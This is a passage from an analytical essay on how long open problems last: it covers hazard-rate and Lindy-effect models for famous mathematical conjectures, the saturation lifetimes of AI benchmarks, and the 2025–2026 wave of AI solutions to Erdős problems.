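Lipton and Regan also calculate that the conflict begins at 43 years if the solution rate is 0.02, a value they take from one of Hisano and Sornette's graphs. The 0.02 line in that graph appears to be the limit set by growth in the number of conjectures, not a solution rate, so the earlier age of 43 years does not follow.

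They conclude that at least one line of reasoning must be wrong and note that data support the constant rate. Those data are weakest for old conjectures, where the disagreement is largest. In the table above, the lognormal model gives a conjecture that has been open for 100 years a median of 97 more years, almost exactly Gott's figure. It fits the same record about as well as the exponential does.

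### Which conjectures people remember

A list of famous conjectures omits most conjectures. Hisano and Sornette suspect that such lists include far too few of those that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, since a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting attempts to solve it or by playing an important part in mathematics.

The list may be missing many conjectures that were solved quickly or posed recently. The 20-year cut removed 18 solved conjectures and only 4 open ones. In the paper's preferred model, with growth of 2% and a hazard of 1%, about 45% of all recorded lifetimes and ages should fall below 20 years. With 42 solved and 80 open conjectures above the cut, that implies about 34 solved and 66 open ones below it (this calculation is not in the paper). The list has about half of the expected quick solutions and almost none of the expected young open conjectures,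 presumably because a conjecture from the 1990s had not had time to become famous by 2012.

Leaving out conjectures that were solved quickly makes young conjectures look harder than they are, while leaving out open ones makes them look easier. The second gap is much larger in the list, so the hazard rate among young conjectures looks too high. This can look like a Lindy effect, with a high rate in the first 20 years and a lower one afterwards, even if the true rate is constant.

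Bergal adds that people probably remember recently solved conjectures more readily. This matters because mathematicians haven't always stated conjectures at the same rate, and recent solutions include many recent conjectures, which can only have had short lifetimes. Because of all these biases, the estimates apply only to conjectures that have become famous. Forecasting an obscure open problem in AI theory would require a different list.

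### P versus NP by 2024

Hisano and Sornette ended by revisiting Arbesman and Courtland's question. They put the chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024 at 41% and called the earlier 50% "rather optimistic but still of the right order of magnitude". They say that the calculation combines a rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians. The figure equals

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41,

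which contains the constant rate and the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, with no term for growth.

Hisano and Sornette's 41% is therefore the chance of a solution by 2024 that a forecaster in 1971 should have given. By 2012 the problem had been open for 41 years, but under a constant hazard those years do not affect the chance of a solution in the next 12. That chance was 1 − exp(−0.01 × 12), or about 11%. Hisano and Sornette do not make this correction. Arbesman and Courtland's 50% may need a similar one. If it also counts from 1971, and the hazard was constant, the chance of a solution by 2024 was about 17% at the end of 2010.

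Other models also give low figures for 2012 to 2024. Bergal's rate gives 7%, and Hisano and Sornette's three alternative curves give 9%, 12% and 21%. Gott's rule gives 12/53, or 23%.

Nobody had solved P versus NP by the end of 2024. All these corrected forecasts made that the likely result, so it barely helps to choose between them. It counts slightly against the 50% forecast, since someone who in 2012 gave equal weight to a 50% and an 11% chance of a solution by then should have moved to weights of 36% and 64%. The result does not show that P versus NP is harder than other famous conjectures, because at a hazard of 0.01 per year most conjectures stay open longer than 53 years. It also does not answer Bolton's objection, because even at a hazard of 0.02 per year the problem had a 79% chance of still being open in 2024.

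The starting date matters here too. Lipton and Regan date P versus NP from a letter that Kurt Gödel sent to John von Neumann in 1956, which made the problem 63 years old when they wrote. Gott's rule then gives a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. Starting from 1956 would also raise Hisano and Sornette's estimate from 41% to 49%, but their corrected estimate would stay at 11%.

Lipton and Regan also ask whether a conjecture takes longer to settle when mathematicians disagree about the answer, but they find little data on problems other than P versus NP, which the computer scientist Bill Gasarch has covered in polls. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* reports that the share of respondents who thought that P does not equal NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012, while the share who thought they were equal stayed at 9%. It is not clear that greater agreement means a proof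 is near. A few respondents, 4% in 2002 and 3% in 2012, thought that the question is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics. If they are right, no proof from those axioms can settle it, and every model that assumes an eventual solution gives too short a forecast.

Following all 84 conjectures that were open in 2012 would be a better test than looking at one famous problem. A hazard of 0.01 predicts that about 9.5 of them would be solved by 2024, and Bergal's rate predicts about 5.8. Chance would move either count by two or three, so even this test could easily fail to tell the two rates apart.

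## How long AI benchmarks have lasted

Mathematical conjectures last so long that most of their record is still incomplete. AI *benchmarks*, the sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare systems, last much less time. Many have gone from launch to near-perfect scores within a few years, so they should offer more finished cases. But the end of a benchmark is harder to date than a proof, because the best score rises gradually and may never reach 100%, since some answers in the key are wrong.

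### From decades to years

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plots the best scores on popular benchmarks over time, scaled so that each benchmark's first result is −1 and human performance is 0. It concludes that machines used to take decades to pass human performance and now routinely take a few years. Its clearest example is GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Wang, Singh and colleagues published it in April 2018 (*GLUE*) and thought the methods of the time could not solve it, but *Dynabench* reports that it saturated within a year.

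Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) updated the plot and claimed that SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, saturated even faster, but the dates do not support this. SuperGLUE came out in May 2019, and according to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model first beat its human baseline 19 months later, on 29 December 2020, by 89.9 to 89.8. The benchmarks that followed SuperGLUE had slightly less steep curves in the updated plot, though most were close to saturation by 2023. Both plots also make recent benchmarks look short-lived, because those still open have no end point yet.

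*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 654 had enough results to trace how the record score changed, and these gave 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use several measures. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape. In 460 the record rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. Ott and colleagues add that quick flattening was especially marked in recent years.

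A curve can flatten before a benchmark is finished. Ott and colleagues point out that models may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest. Their method can't separate these cases from a real ceiling, because it rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a benchmark stuck at 40% looks the same as one stuck at 99%. More than a fifth of the curves jumped after a flat period, so a stalled score shouldn't be treated as permanent. The method also required at least five record scores over at least a year, which excluded any benchmark that models finished in less time.

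### Sixty benchmarks and an index

The most systematic study so far is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added some of under-represented kinds, such as multilingual ones. The final set had 60 benchmarks, from 1 to 114 months old.

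They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the noise to be expected in a test of n questions:

standard error of a score s = √(s(1 − s)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

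index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means noise could easily account for the gap. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error of the difference was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so their index only measures whether the leading models' scores are close together. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with scores of only about 79%, and they accept that this is stagnation. The 29 may therefore include benchmarks that models are far from solving.

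The other feature is that the formula uses the square root of n, so a test of 564 questions is treated as if it had 24. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions for which they list 564 items, the top five scores ran from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a high index of 0.80. With the full 564 in the formula, the gap is 2.3 standard errors and the index is below 0.01, in the lowest of their five categories. (Neither value is in the paper.) In their own sensitivity check, using n instead of its square root barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

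### Age, test size and hidden answers

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because, if each age group had about 20 benchmarks, chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups by about 15 percentage points. In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

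The result for size partly follows from the formula. If scores stay the same, quadrupling the number of questions squares the index, so an index of 0.80 becomes 0.64 and the benchmark no longer counts as saturated. Larger tests do separate models better, but the regression was bound to show this.

After controlling for age, Akhtar and colleagues found that neither a benchmark's citation count nor its answer format (open-ended or multiple-choice) had a significant effect on saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer only because they were younger, at 33 months old on average compared with 49 for English-only ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

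Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with hidden test data were as saturated as public ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. If hiding the data halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four were saturated. The study could therefore easily have missed a large benefit from hiding test data.

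### One look at each benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues observed each benchmark once and recorded whether it was saturated at its present age. If saturation is permanent, the share saturated at age t estimates 1 − S(t), which cannot fall with age, whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant. The table shows this for three Weibull models in which half of all benchmarks are saturated after five years.

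| | Falling hazard (p = 0.5) | Constant hazard (p = 1) | Rising hazard (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share saturated at 1 year | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| Share saturated at 3 years | 42% | 34% | 22% |
| Share saturated at 6 years | 53% | 56% | 63% |
| Chance that one still open at 6 years saturates in the next year | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The finding that older benchmarks are more often saturated is compatible with all three columns, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether a benchmark that has survived for six years is nearly finished or unusually durable.

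If the young group averages about one year old and the old group about seven, the share of benchmarks still open falls only from 57% to 46% in six years. Treating these shares as a survival curve gives a hazard of about 0.56 in the first year and 0.04 a year after that, which would be a very strong Lindy effect.

There are good reasons not to believe this. Developers tend to stop reporting scores on a benchmark that no longer separates their models, and Akhtar and colleagues selected benchmarks still in use, so their sample probably leaves out old saturated ones. Newer benchmarks were also tested on the strongest models from their first month, while those from 2018 were first tested on much weaker ones. Saturation, as the index measures it, is also not permanent. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation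 that a new kind of model can end.

### Eight dated lifetimes

The life table below treats the date of the first published score of 90% or more as the end of a benchmark's life. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses nearly the same threshold, on the grounds that benchmarks stop distinguishing models above it. The table covers eight well-known benchmarks in language, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

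| Benchmark | Launch | First score of 90% or more | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | December 2019 | 20 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2025 | 73 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | November 2025 | 24 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | none by February 2026 | over 13 months |
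| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | none by February 2026 | over 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | by September 2026 | 14 months at most |

Baidu's ERNIE was the first system to pass 90 on GLUE, and Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached 90.3 on SuperGLUE by 6 January 2021. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did so on ARC-AGI-1 a few weeks later. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, was much lower, at about 38% when calculated from the gap and standard error that Akhtar and colleagues published.

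FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% at launch, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. But in June 2026 Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the corrected set counts as a new benchmark, it lasted about three months.

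Other entries depend on similar choices. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% came from sampling 32 answers to each question, and it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4, under the usual procedure. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates SuperGLUE with a geometric mean, which penalises a weak result on any one task more than an ordinary average does. DeBERTa then drops from 90.3 to 87.6 and the human baseline from 89.8 to 88.7, so DeBERTa no longer passes 90 or the human baseline. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, had already warned that a higher average did not mean that machines beat people on every SuperGLUE task.

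The 90% threshold may be out of reach for some benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in nine common benchmarks, with shares ranging from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Krakauer's fitted curves level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, though each fit has only seven or eight data points. Under the 90% rule, a benchmark that levelled off at 88% would never end. A threshold of 80% would avoid this, but it would change the table. ARC-AGI-1 would have ended in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, after 61 months instead of 73. ARC-AGI-2 would have ended after 11 months.

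### What eight cases can show

The eight benchmarks were observed for a total of 214 months, and six of them ended in that time. If the hazard is constant, it is about 0.34 a year, which gives a mean lifetime of 36 months and a median of 25. The Kaplan–Meier median is 20 months. One standard error either way gives a constant-hazard mean of 25 to 60 months. Even 60 months is far below the 100 or 170 years estimated for famous conjectures.

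No benchmark ended in its first year, four ended in their second, and two ended later. If the hazard were constant, there would be only about a 7% chance of no endings in the first year. The lack of early endings probably comes from how the benchmarks were chosen, since lists of well-known benchmarks, like lists of famous conjectures, tend to leave out those that ended quickly. The hazard looks lower after the second year, but 49 of the 64 months of observation in that period come from ARC-AGI-1 alone, so this is weak evidence for a Lindy effect.

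Even eight overstates the amount of independent evidence. GLUE and SuperGLUE came from largely the same team, ARC-AGI-2 is a sequel to ARC-AGI-1, and one strong model can finish several benchmarks at once. Krakauer found that a single shared factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five common benchmarks. His samples are small, and the factor weakened once specialised reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but scores clearly tend to rise together.

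### Are lifetimes shrinking?

Stanford HAI reports that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. The same chapter later says that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years, which is a different claim. Lifetimes seem to have halved across the eight benchmarks. The four from 2018 to 2020 lasted an average of 38 months. Of the four from 2023 to 2025, two have ended, after 24 and 14 months, an average of 19.

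Most of that difference comes from leaving out the open benchmarks. Including their time under observation gives the newer group a mean of 31 months, while the older group's mean stays at 38 because all four of its benchmarks have ended. Allowing for chance, the newer group's hazard could range from about a fifth of the older group's to nearly seven times as high.

The comparison depends on the two open cases, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2. If the best scores on both were still below 90% at the end of September 2026, the newer group's mean would also be 38 months. If models had passed 90% on both in March 2026, the mean would be about 16 months. Models were close enough to 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 that they have probably passed it since. They were not that close on Humanity's Last Exam, although Stanford HAI reports that frontier models gained 30 points on it in one year.

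Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, comes closest to disputing the trend. On the organisation's podcast, the host suggested that most benchmarks now last months and the very good ones a year or two. Burnham called this pessimism "over-updating". His example was GPQA, a benchmark built in 2023, before reasoning models, which in his view saturated only in the winter of 2025. Reasoning models raised GPQA scores sharply without saturating it, while some mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as OpenAI released o1. He attributes GPQA's longevity to the effort put into it, including review of its questions by many experts.

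Burnham accepts that benchmarks in the older style are ending. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within hours, as obsolete. It proposes dropping at least one of those restrictions, for instance by setting problems that no human has solved. He disagrees about whether designers can still make durable benchmarks if they spend more on them. GPQA is one success, but the eight lifetimes are consistent with both his view and Stanford HAI's.

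### Age, calendar year and release year

Even with many more cases, three explanations for a benchmark's ending would be hard to separate. A benchmark may become easier to beat with age, as its questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to it. It may fall because of the calendar year, since every benchmark faces stronger models in 2026 than in 2022. Or its release year may matter, because designers in some years set harder tests than in others. Statisticians call these age, period and cohort effects. The trouble is that

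calendar year = release year + age,

so any two of the three fix the third.

Suppose the hazard was 0.2 in 2020 and has grown by 30% each calendar year since. A benchmark released in 2023 then has a hazard of 0.2 × 1.3⁵, or 0.74, in 2025. Alternatively, suppose the calendar year has no effect, but the hazard starts 30% higher for each release year after 2020 and rises by 30% with each year of a benchmark's age. The same benchmark's hazard in 2025 is then 0.2 × 1.3³ × 1.3², which is also 0.74. Both explanations give the same hazard for every benchmark in every year, so no amount of data on solution dates can distinguish them.

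A Lindy effect can be hidden in the same way. The hazard could fall by 10% with each year of age and by 10% for each later release year, while rising by 44% with each calendar year. The predictions are again identical, because 1.44 × 0.9 is about 1.3. The accounts make different predictions only if conditions change. If models stopped improving, the hazard would stay level in the first account, keep rising in the second, and fall as benchmarks aged in the third.

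Akhtar and colleagues face an extreme version of this problem. They looked at all their benchmarks at about the same time, so they cannot separate the effect of a benchmark's age from the effect of when it was released. They suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have optimised against them for longer, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. Designers in 2018 may instead have set easier tests.

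Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. A sudden jump in one calendar year, affecting benchmarks of every age, would show up as a period effect. Burnham describes three such jumps, around GPT-4, around the first reasoning models, and when coding agents began to work well. The life table has a small example in GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, which passed 90% within a few weeks of each other in late 2025, at ages 24 and 73 months. The threshold model of rising capability would predict this, though it is one coincidence among eight benchmarks.

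Another option is to replace one of the three dates with a measurement. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index could replace the calendar year, or the best score at launch could replace the release year as a rough measure of difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues list 38.8% as the best score on GPQA Diamond when it came out, against about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, yet Tier 4 lasted for less time. Faster progress could explain that. So could the fact that a computer can check Tier 4 answers, if models improve quickly on such tasks once they can do them at all.

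Designers also choose how hard to make a new benchmark based on what current models can do. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, said on the podcast that he had planned MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs, as a very hard benchmark, but models saturated many of its early tasks before he released it. Burnham recommends first trying a few hard tasks on current models and moving to a different project if the models succeed. If designers follow that advice, a benchmark's lifetime will depend partly on how far ahead of current models they aimed, which can't be read from its age or release date.

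## Erdős problems since 2025, a fixed list followed forward

People usually compile lists of conjectures and benchmarks after many of the cases have ended, so fame and memory influence which ones are included. The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, come closer to a controlled test. He posed well over a thousand questions in papers and letters, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website. By 1 September 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

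Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 of the problems by August 2025, before anyone knew which ones AI systems would solve. Nearly all date from 1931 to 1996, so they were roughly 30 to 95 years old in 2026. After Bloom compiled the list, the effort spent on problems of every age rose suddenly. A jump like this can separate the effect of the calendar year from the effect of age, which steady trends cannot. It falls short of an experiment because people chose which problems to try, and nobody kept a similar set of problems away from the models.

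### Old solutions and new proofs

The early successes were mostly literature searches. A problem is "open" on Bloom's site if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open. The company faced a backlash because some of its researchers had presented these finds as mathematical breakthroughs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

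Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

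Later that month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 of the open problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. Those nine were solved when the old papers came out. Dating all 13 solutions to January 2026 would more than triple that month's solution rate and overstate how long old problems stayed open, by 48 years for problem 333.

In May a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, according to the Russian-language report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count the nine statements as seven problems,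 of which the agent clearly resolved only four. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two are still open because the agent proved only parts or variants of them.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. Bloom counts the problem among the few solved by AI that were already famous in their field and had many papers and partial results behind them.

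On the day before the announcement, Gott's rule gave the conjecture a median of 80 more years unsolved and a 1.2% chance of being resolved within a year. The rule's 95% interval for the remaining time began at two years, so the resolution fell outside it. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the interval fails in the last fortieth of every problem's lifetime, and the conjecture is an example here only because someone has just resolved it.

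Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that belief in the conjecture had probably limited progress. She thinks the experts who later studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it a lucky case in which experts had tried and missed something. If they are right, mathematicians spent most of the 80 years trying to prove a false statement, and the conjecture's age made it look harder to refute than it was.

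The solution also affected other problems. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. Any estimate that treats solutions as independent will therefore be too confident.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom had criticised using his whole site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people had already put into them. In August 2026 he picked the ones that seemed to him the hardest and most interesting of the 652 still open, including only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI turned his selection of 68 conjectures, which cover 65 problems, into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős.

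A model resolves a conjecture by submitting a Lean proof of it or of its negation. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, which was over the budget. In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, Astra resolved problems 1, 548 and 571 as well. Those five solutions together cost more than $220,000 in computation, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

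The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but the Lean version that others later wrote took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

### Seventeen solutions by 29 October

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, counts solutions by humans or machines. Its latest update, on 29 October 2026, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The page still showed that count on 23 November, so observation has to end on 29 October.

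If 51 of the 68 conjectures were still open after about 75 days (0.205 years), the hazard rate was −ln(51/68)/0.205, or 1.4 a year. The rate lies between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on which day in August the count starts. The historical rate for famous conjectures is about 0.01 a year. The table shows how many solutions different rules would have predicted over those 75 days.

| Rule | Expected solutions among the 68 |
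|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.01 a year | 0.14 |
| Gott's rule, if every problem is 60 years old | 0.23 |
| Effort rule, with computation growing fivefold a year | 19 |
| Actual count | 17 |

The effort rule, under which the chance that a problem is still open halves whenever cumulative computation doubles, comes very close in the table but fails over a longer period. Bloom's site listed nearly 1,000 problems in August 2025, and under the rule fewer than 200 of those should have been open a year later. Even if every problem Bloom added later was open, the rule would allow at most about 450 open problems, but there were 652. The agreement in the table probably reflects one large jump that happened to fall within a short window.

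The 17 solutions were also spread unevenly over the window. Epoch AI had reported five by 1 September. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which Epoch AI says solved many of the 68 problems. A stronger model that tries every problem in the same week will quickly solve the ones within its reach, then make no more progress until the next model arrives. If the hazard stays at 1.4 a year, only about 17 of the 68 should still be open in August 2027. If the October release was mostly a single sweep, far more than 17 will still be open then.

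There are other reasons for caution. Publicity may have drawn effort to these problems, since a company that solves one gets a result that outsiders have already judged important. Bloom chose hard problems, which should lower the rate, but they come mainly from number theory and combinatorics, where language models have done best, and that should raise it. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so a single new idea could settle several.

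The historical rate may also be the wrong comparison. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before any AI system had solved an Erdős problem, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved. If about 400 problems were open on average, that is roughly 0.17 changes per open problem per year, many times the historical rate. Some of those changes recorded older proofs, but putting the problems on a public list probably sped up solutions too.

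The database as a whole fits the lower figure. With 652 of its 1,217 problems still open, the hazard over their lifetimes is about 0.011 a year if they are 55 years old on average. The hazard during the surge of late 2026 is therefore more than a hundred times the long-run rate and about eight times the rate just before AI systems arrived.

### Failures without a record

Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts were made to get most of the solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Outsiders can't calculate a company's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried.

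On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

A few teams have published the number of problems they tried.

| Run | Problems or statements tried | Solved | Share |
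|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new, 13 with old solutions | 0.6% or 1.9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 | 9 by its own count, 4 beyond dispute | 2.5% or 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection, August 2026 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Four other models on the same selection | 272 attempts | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | 9% |

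Until the summer of 2026, the success rate in these runs was about 1% to 2%. The 9% for October is not strictly comparable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a group can contain several related arguments, and some groups report progress on a problem without solving it. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems itself. But it says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the higher success rate does not seem to come from using far more computation on each problem.

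Public logs by hobbyists are less reliable. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* marks a problem as solved when a model outputs a claimed solution, even if no mathematician has checked it. Left to Solve, a website that lets anyone set an AI agent to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch on 26 November. According to *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* in Tom's Guide, some are valid proofs of statements that were mistranslated into Lean, so they may not solve the original problems, and many concern integer sequences that few people had studied.

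Leaving out failed attempts inflates a model's success rate but not the hazard rate on Bloom's fixed list, because an unsolved problem counts as open however many unreported attempts have failed. We don't know how much effort went into the problems, however, so we can't tell whether the hazard rate reflects better models or more attempts.

### Easy problems first

When Bloom started the site, he expected modern techniques to clear up many of the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". That forecast assumes a mixed population, and it seems to have come true at least in part. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. Bloom estimated that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems as hard and significant as the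 68.

Repeated trials on the same problem can show that a population is mixed, as they did for Proschan's air conditioners. Epoch AI ran such trials with a single model.

| Problem | Astra's attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

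Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the probability of solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be about one in seven million. The problems clearly differ in difficulty for this model, although the budgets and settings also varied between attempts. All 172 attempts on problems other than the five solved ones failed. If each of those attempts had even a 1.7% chance of success, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one success.

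When a list mixes easy and hard problems, the overall rate of solutions can rise even as the easy ones run out, if models improve fast enough. Suppose that 100 of 652 open problems are easy, with a hazard of 1% a year, and the other 552 are hard, with a hazard of 0.1%. The average hazard is 0.24%. If better models make every hazard 50 times higher, researchers solve about 39 easy problems and 27 hard ones in the next year, which is 10% of the total. If the models then stop improving, researchers solve 8.5% of the remaining problems in the following year, because a smaller share of them are easy. If the models instead improve enough to double every hazard, researchers solve 15%.

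Falling success at a fixed level of ability therefore suggests a mixed population, and the Astra attempts show this pattern. A better check would compare Bloom's 68 problems with the 587 open problems he did not choose. If he judged difficulty correctly and models try all the problems, the share solved by any given date should be smaller among the 68 than among the 587.

However, the problems that are hard for Bloom may not be the ones that are hard for a machine. He warned that some of the 68 might have surprisingly simple solutions, and Astra disproved problem 74 for as little as $47.

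### Whether older problems lasted longer

The Lindy effect predicts that older problems on Bloom's list survived the surge more often than younger ones. Testing this requires the year Erdős posed each problem. Neither the benchmark's web page nor its paper gives those years for the 68 problems, but someone could compile them from the problem histories on Bloom's site.

The few available dates show no clear relationship between a problem's age and whether it was solved. Problem 1, which asks how densely one can pack numbers whose subsets all have different sums, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. In August 2026, Gott's rule gave it a median of 95 more years, and Astra disproved it within weeks. But if age made no difference, the oldest of the 68 would still have had a 25% chance of being among the 17 solved. Erdős published the unit distance conjecture in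 the same 1946 paper as a conjecture about how many different distances n points must determine. The second conjecture, problem 89 on Bloom's list, was still open in August, three months after the counterexample to the first.

Dates from announcements are poor evidence because companies choose what to announce partly by a problem's age. A 95-year-old problem makes a better headline than one from 1990, and the ten results OpenAI announced in August all concerned problems that had seen no progress for a decade or more.

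Even complete dates for the 68 might not show whether age matters. Suppose half the problems were 40 years old and half were 80, and the surge multiplied every hazard by the same factor. Under Gott's rule, the younger half would be twice as likely to be solved, so it should account for about 11 of the 17 solutions, compared with 8 or 9 if age made no difference. Chance typically moves the count by two. With 200 dated solutions from the whole database, the expected counts would be 133 and 100, which would be easy to tell apart.

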